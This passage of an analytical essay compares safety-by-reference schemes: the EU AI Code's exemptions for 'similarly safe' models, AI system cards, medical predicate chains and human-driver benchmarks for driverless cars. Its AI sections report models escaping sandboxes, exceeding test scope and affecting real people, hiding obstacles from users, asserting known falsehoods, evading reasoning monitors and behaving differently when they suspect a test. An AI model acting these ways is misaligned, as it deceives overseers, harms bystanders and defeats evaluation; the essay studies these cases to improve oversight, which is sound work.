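Because the comparison is separate for each risk, a model may qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

On the benchmarks, a lower score counts as safer, because more capable models can do more harm. A new flagship model is usually more capable than its predecessor, so the predecessor usually can't serve as its reference. The rule is more useful for a smaller model that follows a larger one. The experts who chaired the drafting cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and many of those will be much less capable than the leading ones.

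The third condition for the new model depends on what its developer knows. A developer who runs fewer tests will know of fewer differences. The Code partly compensates by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but it doesn't quantify the margin.

Suppose a reference model answers 60 percent of 200 questions about cyberattacks correctly, and a new model answers 58 percent of 200 similar questions correctly. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the new model could easily be more capable than the reference. It would have to score about 8 points below the reference before evaluators could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it is not more capable. Testing both models on the same questions would usually reduce this margin.

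A model that qualifies escapes the following duties.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment before release | Required | Required, except for waived parts |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Required if the developer can find qualified ones | Waived |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Waived |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
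| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Waived |

The developer still has to send the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both models meet the conditions.

The Code uses a second, simpler comparison for security. A developer need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little that isn't already public. The reference model can therefore belong to a competitor, and it does not have to be safe.

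### Older models and chains of references

A model marketed before July 2025 can become a reference without the full assessment. Without this exception, there would have been no references when the Code came out, because no model had yet completed the Code's process. The exception becomes less useful over time. The drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, and a new model that uses one of these as its reference cannot be more capable than that reference. But the exception has no end date, and the requirement that there be no reasonable grounds for concern is weak protection when nobody has examined the old model closely.

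Measure 1.2 of the Code requires the full assessment before every release, and the exemptions remove only parts of it, chiefly the outside evaluation. The Code does not state whether a model that used the exemptions has "completed" the process, so it is unclear whether that model can become a reference for newer ones.

On a lenient reading it has, because its developer did everything the Code required. Model B could then qualify by comparison with A, and C by comparison with B, without outside experts evaluating B or C. The small increases in capability that the Code allows could also add up as the reference moves from one model to the next. On a strict reading, B could not serve as a reference until its developer completed the waived parts. The strict reading fits the text better, because Appendix 2 describes the exempted evaluations as parts of the full process that a developer must complete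 if the exemption ends. It is also safer, and the Commission could remove the doubt with a short clarification.

### When a reference loses its status

If a reference model stops qualifying, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the duties it had skipped. The Code does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. However, the developer may have to update the newer model's report sooner if the reference model is involved in a serious incident, because the Code lists incidents with similar models among the reasons to reconsider whether a risk is acceptable.

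The Code is still voluntary in late 2026, but the Act's obligations are binding. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers use the exemptions, because developers justify them in reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its test results, makes a similar argument under the company's own safety policy. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

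Anthropic published that argument on July 24, 2026. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. After such incidents were disclosed, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low.

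Fable 5 may still have been an acceptable reference, because the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with it, and a low risk can be acceptable. But the case for Opus 5 relied on a rating that Anthropic later revised, and no comparison between the two models could have revealed a fault they shared. This episode also suggests that six months is a long time. If Fable 5 had lost its status on August 4, the deadline would have been in February 2027, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 before then, on November 9.

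### Choosing the predecessor in a system card

Developers choose which earlier models appear in a system card, and this choice can determine how large an improvement looks. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. In November 2026, the cybersecurity news site Help Net Security reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

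The rate of leaving the sandbox is 92 percent lower than Mythos 5's but only 0.2 percentage points lower than Opus 5.5's. Confirming the difference from Opus 5.5 would take about 42,000 independent scenarios for each model. A requirement to do no worse than Mythos 5 would have allowed a rate 36 percentage points higher, which means accepting a model that left the sandbox in more than a third of scenarios.

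Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) compares the new models' speed with that of their immediate predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which the company rated as low severity. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

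An absolute rating can give a different verdict from a comparison with the predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 would therefore fail a requirement to be no riskier than its predecessor.

A comparison favors the new model if the test targets a known fault of the old one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a later note to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

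OpenAI also described GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it did better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. The company named two measures, safe handling of unsafe requests and avoidance of unnecessary refusals. Using both prevents a model from looking safer just because it refuses everything, but both are averages, so the improvement doesn't establish dominance.

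### A release with mixed results

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers such omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

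*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, notes two other declines. The new models were initially easier to jailbreak, which OpenAI partly corrected by adjusting what they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A requirement to be no worse than the previous version on any measure would have blocked the release. OpenAI instead weighed the comparison alongside capability thresholds and safeguards.

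Mowshowitz argues that a new model that only matches the previous one's scores is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The second reason is persuasive. If both models exceed their instructions in 2 percent of tasks, but users give the newer one longer tasks and access to more systems, the newer one can cause more harm.

Comparisons also depend on which safeguards are active. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of biological risk. With the full production safeguards, every variant refused the requests in a test about evading biological screening. An early variant tested without the separate filters around the model rarely refused, a weakness that earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not shown. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request.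 A comparison of the complete systems would have found no difference, because the filters hid the decline in the model itself. An outside evaluator found the problem, which is also a reason not to waive outside evaluation for models that look similar to their reference.

A series of small changes can be hard to judge even when each comparison is fair. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a test of biological risk in which graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce participants' work without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that this did not cross Anthropic's next risk threshold. But he objects that nobody knows what higher number would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method would detect a dangerous change in advance. Setting an absolute limit before testing would address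 the first objection.

### Models that suspect a test

Comparing versions requires assuming that both models behave in tests roughly as they do in use, or at least that tests distort their behavior equally. This assumption fails if the newer model recognizes tests more often. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said makes its real behavior harder to predict.

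Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, a its failure rate when it does, and b its failure rate when it does not. The measured failure rate is

s·a + (1 − s)·b.

In the following invented example, both models behave well when they suspect a test.

| Model | Suspects a test (s) | Failure rate if suspicious (a) | Failure rate otherwise (b) | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
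| Old version | 20% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% |
| New version | 80% | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |

The new version appears much safer, but it fails twice as often in situations it doesn't classify as tests. If neither version classifies real use as a test, releasing the new one doubles the failure rate.

The error can also go the other way. A model that believes a network is simulated may take risks it would avoid on a real one, which makes a greater than b. A version that suspects simulations more often would then look worse than it is. A developer cannot correct the comparison by adding a margin unless they know how suspicion affects each model.

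Tests also provide less information as models more often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. That would leave 40 of 1,000 scenarios in which it did not raise the possibility. If the same share applied to the separate sandbox test, the measured rate of 3.1 percent would be compatible with any rate from 0 to 78 percent in the remaining scenarios. The true rate there is probably far below 78 percent, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it.

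Developers could limit the comparison to scenarios where neither version's output suggests that it suspects a test. But Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra could be aware of a test without showing it. The remaining scenarios may also be unusual. More realistic tests would improve the evaluation of both versions, as long as the developer reruns the old version on them.

Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. At that rate, a million completions contain fewer than 100 such actions, so comparing versions requires many completions. Users may also give the newer version harder tasks, and the evidence is available only after people have started using the model.

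Test awareness also weakens safety arguments based on a developer's past models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in current ones. It also lists two limitations that affect this claim: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

### Successive references in medicine

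Medical regulators have decades of experience with chains of comparisons. In drug trials, the main worry is bio-creep, the drift described earlier. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of non-inferiority trials, varying the quality of new drugs, the choice of comparator and whether the comparator's effect changed between trials. They rarely saw bio-creep lead to the approval of ineffective or harmful drugs unless the comparator's effect changed. The observational study of non-inferiority margins mentioned earlier was less reassuring, but it concerned gradual losses of benefit, which can occur long before a drug becomes ineffective.

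Regulators limit bio-creep by tying each comparison to evidence of an absolute benefit. The international guideline ICH E9 (1998) recommends a widely used comparator whose benefit is clear from well-designed superiority trials. A drug that has only passed a non-inferiority trial does not meet this standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance adds that the permitted loss must be smaller than the comparator's whole effect relative to placebo. Trials commonly require the new drug to preserve at least half of that effect.

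The rules for medical devices allow longer chains of comparisons. Under the 510(k) process, the FDA clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market with the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. Devices sold before May 28, 1976 can serve as predicates without having passed a premarket review, much like the older AI models in the EU Code. A device cleared by comparison can immediately become a predicate for the next, which the strict reading of the Code does not allow for AI models.

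*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one artificial hip through 95 earlier devices over about five decades. The manufacturer had recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. The FDA said in 2018 that nearly 20 percent of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

The FDA bars predicates that it has removed from the market or that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated, but a voluntary recall does not automatically disqualify a device. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices were about six times as likely to undergo the most serious class of recall if their predicates had undergone one. The predicates may not have caused the later failures, since some types of device are riskier than others. In 2023 the FDA proposed that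 manufacturers choose predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The recall of a predicate does not end the clearance of devices that relied on it, whereas the EU Code at least sets a six-month deadline.

The FDA clears AI devices through the same process. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) studied devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from devices that did not use AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, so good performance by an early device may provide little evidence about a later one. When the study was published, few recalls had affected the AI components, but the devices had not been in use for long.

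## Human drivers as the reference for automated vehicles

Driverless taxis and human drivers do the same job on the same streets, so developers and regulators can compare a learned policy with humans over hundreds of millions of miles. Human driving is the standard for release and continued use, whether or not a company also trained its policy on it. But there is no agreement on which human driver to use. The main candidates are the average driver, an average adjusted for roads and vehicles, a simulated driver who always pays attention, and the "careful and competent" driver of UN and UK rules.

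### Average human crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US auto insurers fund, compared crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless taxis and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In about 50 million driverless miles, the taxis had 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

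*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers of 56.7 million miles in the same four cities, divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99), and those that deployed an airbag 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98). Single-vehicle crashes and crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the IIHS study's findings are in the same direction.

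Neither study shows how safe other companies' vehicles are. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across companies, which does not require mileage. But a company could have the same mix as human drivers and twice as many crashes, so this method cannot establish dominance.

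### Severity levels as a test of dominance

To connect crash rates with dominance, we can treat each mile as an episode and the harm in that mile as its cost. Let r(s) be the number of crashes per million miles at or above severity s. The automated vehicle dominates human drivers in the first order if

r_vehicle(s) ≤ r_human(s) for every severity s.

We can use each published crash rate to check this inequality at one severity. The words "at or above" matter because a safer vehicle may turn severe crashes into mild ones. In the invented example below, the automated vehicle dominates human drivers even though it has more minor crashes.

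| Crashes per 100 million miles | Minor | Serious | Fatal | Minor or worse | Serious or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 10 | 2 | 112 | 12 |
| Automated vehicle | 105 | 3 | 1 | 109 | 4 |

Waymo publishes results at several levels of severity. The table compares its figures through December 2025 with those for an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

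| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 544 | about 663 | about 119 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 83% | 230 | about 277 | about 47 |
| Serious injury or worse | 92% | 35 | about 38 | about 3 |

The reduction is at least as large for serious crashes as for all injury crashes, as a developer testing for dominance would hope. (The middle row is a separate measure of impact, because an airbag can deploy when no one is injured.) But the last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 77 to 98 percent, even if we know the human rate exactly.

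There is even less data on deaths. The last row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show that deaths fell. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Over that distance, a vehicle with the same rate would have about an 11 percent chance of having no fatal crash. Showing a lower rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 470 million with one.

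Results for a single new city are even less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo counted no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A vehicle only as safe as that driver would also have no serious crashes over that distance 30 percent of the time.

### Unreported crashes, different roads and newer cars

Police records miss about half of all crashes by human drivers and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS. Companies operating driverless cars had to report even minor scrapes until the federal rules changed in 2025. Comparing the two sets of records directly would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

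The IIHS researchers dealt with this by reading the companies' crash reports and keeping only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted every crash that deployed an airbag, but usually not one where someone complained of pain and then left. These decisions require judgment, but the main result would hold even if the researchers had made large errors. If they had wrongly dropped one Waymo crash for every one they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 36 percent lower than the human rate.

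An earlier Waymo study corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type. It covered 7.1 million miles and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Location can matter as much as driving skill. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, and the combined benchmark for all its cities is 0.21. A vehicle that drove exactly like a Phoenix driver, and only in Phoenix, would look 52 percent safer than the combined benchmark. Comparing the vehicles in each city with that city's human drivers removes this error, but it does not show how the vehicles would perform elsewhere. Analysts quoted by Quartz note that the vehicles use only urban roads mapped in advance.

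Human drivers also have older cars on average. To adjust for this, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with two human references, the whole driving population and drivers of the newest vehicles, which have modern driver assistance.

| Reference | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
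| Drivers of the newest vehicles | 86% | 90% |

Changing the reference hardly affects Waymo's result because its lead is so large. But the figures imply that drivers of the newest vehicles had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. An automated vehicle with 10 percent fewer claims than the average would therefore do better than drivers in general but worse than drivers of the newest vehicles. Neither comparison establishes dominance, because the number of claims does not measure how severe the injuries were.

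### A driver who always pays attention

The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Suppose impaired and distracted people drive 5 percent of all miles and have 40 percent of all crashes. Everyone else then crashes at 63 percent of the average rate (0.60/0.95). An automated vehicle with a crash rate 20 percent below the average would have 27 percent more crashes per mile than attentive, sober drivers.

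We cannot find the crash rate of attentive drivers just by removing certain crashes from the records. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) that drivers who stay off their phones are more likely to do other distracting things, so subtraction overstates the benefit.

Waymo built a simulated driver called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. No real person is this consistent, because everyone looks away sometimes. NIEON's response time comes from a statistical model of real drivers who were watching the road when a crash threatened, and depends on how quickly the danger became clear. It then brakes hard and may also swerve.

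*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON as an acceptance criterion. Engineers can make it stricter by shortening the response time, which is much like choosing a higher percentile of human drivers. This makes the standard measurable, but it also lets the company under test decide how strict the standard is.

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the company's system and NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the simulations were for. The researchers replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's system. When the system replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, it avoided every crash. The table covers the 36 potentially avoidable cases in which the system had to respond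 to someone else's action.

| Driver | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by urgent braking or steering | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human driver | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Waymo, with NIEON taking over in an emergency | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Waymo throughout | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Comparing Waymo's system with the original drivers exaggerates its advantage. The study included only crashes in which someone had died, so the original drivers necessarily avoided none of them. In the same emergencies, NIEON avoids 10 of the 16 crashes, two fewer than Waymo's system.

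The estimated injuries are more informative than the number of crashes. In the 16 emergencies, Waymo's system cut the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and NIEON cut it by 84 percent. Waymo's risk was lower in all six cases where NIEON crashed, and neither crashed in the other ten. Because Waymo's system did at least as well in every case, it first-order dominated NIEON, the attentive driver, on this measure, although 16 simulated emergencies in one city are a small test.

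NIEON is a weak reference for driving before an emergency, because its speed and position are taken from Waymo's vehicle. If Waymo's system approached intersections too fast, NIEON would too, and the comparison might miss the fault. In one case, NIEON had a slightly higher injury risk than the original human driver because the human was driving a little slower. The simulations also include only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any new kinds of crashes that automated vehicles might cause.

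Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at TU Delft. ReD can also anticipate danger and avoid entering a conflict, so it could expose some of the faults that NIEON inherits. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can check it.

### The careful and competent driver in UN and UK rules

The UN's new rules for automated driving require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and UN News (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among their supporters. They are not yet in force as a UN Regulation. Draft Regulation No. 185 would take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026), unless more than one-fifth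 of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

The rules do not define this driver with a number. Instead, manufacturers must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A guidance proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviors or a combination, provided they explain their choice. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same legal standard even if one used a reference that was harder to match.

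An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how large that difference can be. It describes two simulated drivers that regulators can use to decide whether a competent and careful driver could have prevented a crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in front.

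The first model detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. In the events where it braked, it did so a median of half a second later than the real drivers, and it crashed in three events where they had avoided a collision. The second model responds to predicted paths and brakes in proportion to the risk. It never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers and sometimes reacted to small movements that a competent driver would ignore.

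If an automated vehicle crashed in one of those three events, the first model would classify the crash as unpreventable and the second as preventable. A model of a careful driver should have done at least as well as the real drivers, who were probably no better than average, since two-thirds of them were under 35. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

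Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of careful and competent human drivers and for better road safety overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, contains draft principles that set the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers and describe it through behaviors such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. Any human data used for comparison should represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers, which excludes the drunk drivers that an average of all drivers would include.

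The department decided against a numerical target. It expects that automated vehicles will not drive enough miles in Britain for a statistical test in the near future, and crash records arrive only after the decision to authorize a vehicle. It assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. But good behavior in tests cannot rule out rare, severe failures, so this approach relies heavily on the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

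### Better than average or better than careful

When Britain's Law Commissions consulted on how safe automated vehicles should be, all respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions had proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. The government later proposed the competent and careful standard, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

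The best argument for accepting "better than average" is that delaying deployment would lead to more deaths. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, which found that society would benefit more from deploying a slightly better-than-human vehicle early than from waiting for a much better one. But the benefit depends on whose driving the vehicle replaces. In the earlier example, a vehicle 20 percent safer than average would prevent crashes if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, and even more if it mainly took drunk people home, but it would cause additional crashes if it mainly replaced sober, attentive drivers.

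Supporters of a higher standard object to treating current road deaths as normal. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. Some respondents to the British government thought even the careful driver was too low a standard, given what the technology can do. Survey research by DG Cities suggests a standard above the careful driver could significantly increase public support.

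The Department for Transport replies that nobody has defined a standard higher than ordinary careful driving, and that adding to the UN's requirements would delay vehicles that could make roads safer. The delay would be a real drawback, but the first objection is weaker because Waymo's adjustable response time already offers one measurable way to set such a standard, at least in emergencies.

The choice of reference may make little practical difference for Waymo's injury crashes. If attentive drivers crash at 63 percent of the average rate, as in the invented example, a vehicle with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average still has about 71 percent fewer than attentive drivers. The choice matters much more for a new company whose vehicles are only slightly safer than average.

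Under the British draft, developers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, which an overall improvement could hide. In Waymo's figures through December 2025, injury crashes were 92 percent less frequent for pedestrians, 85 percent for cyclists and 81 percent for motorcyclists.
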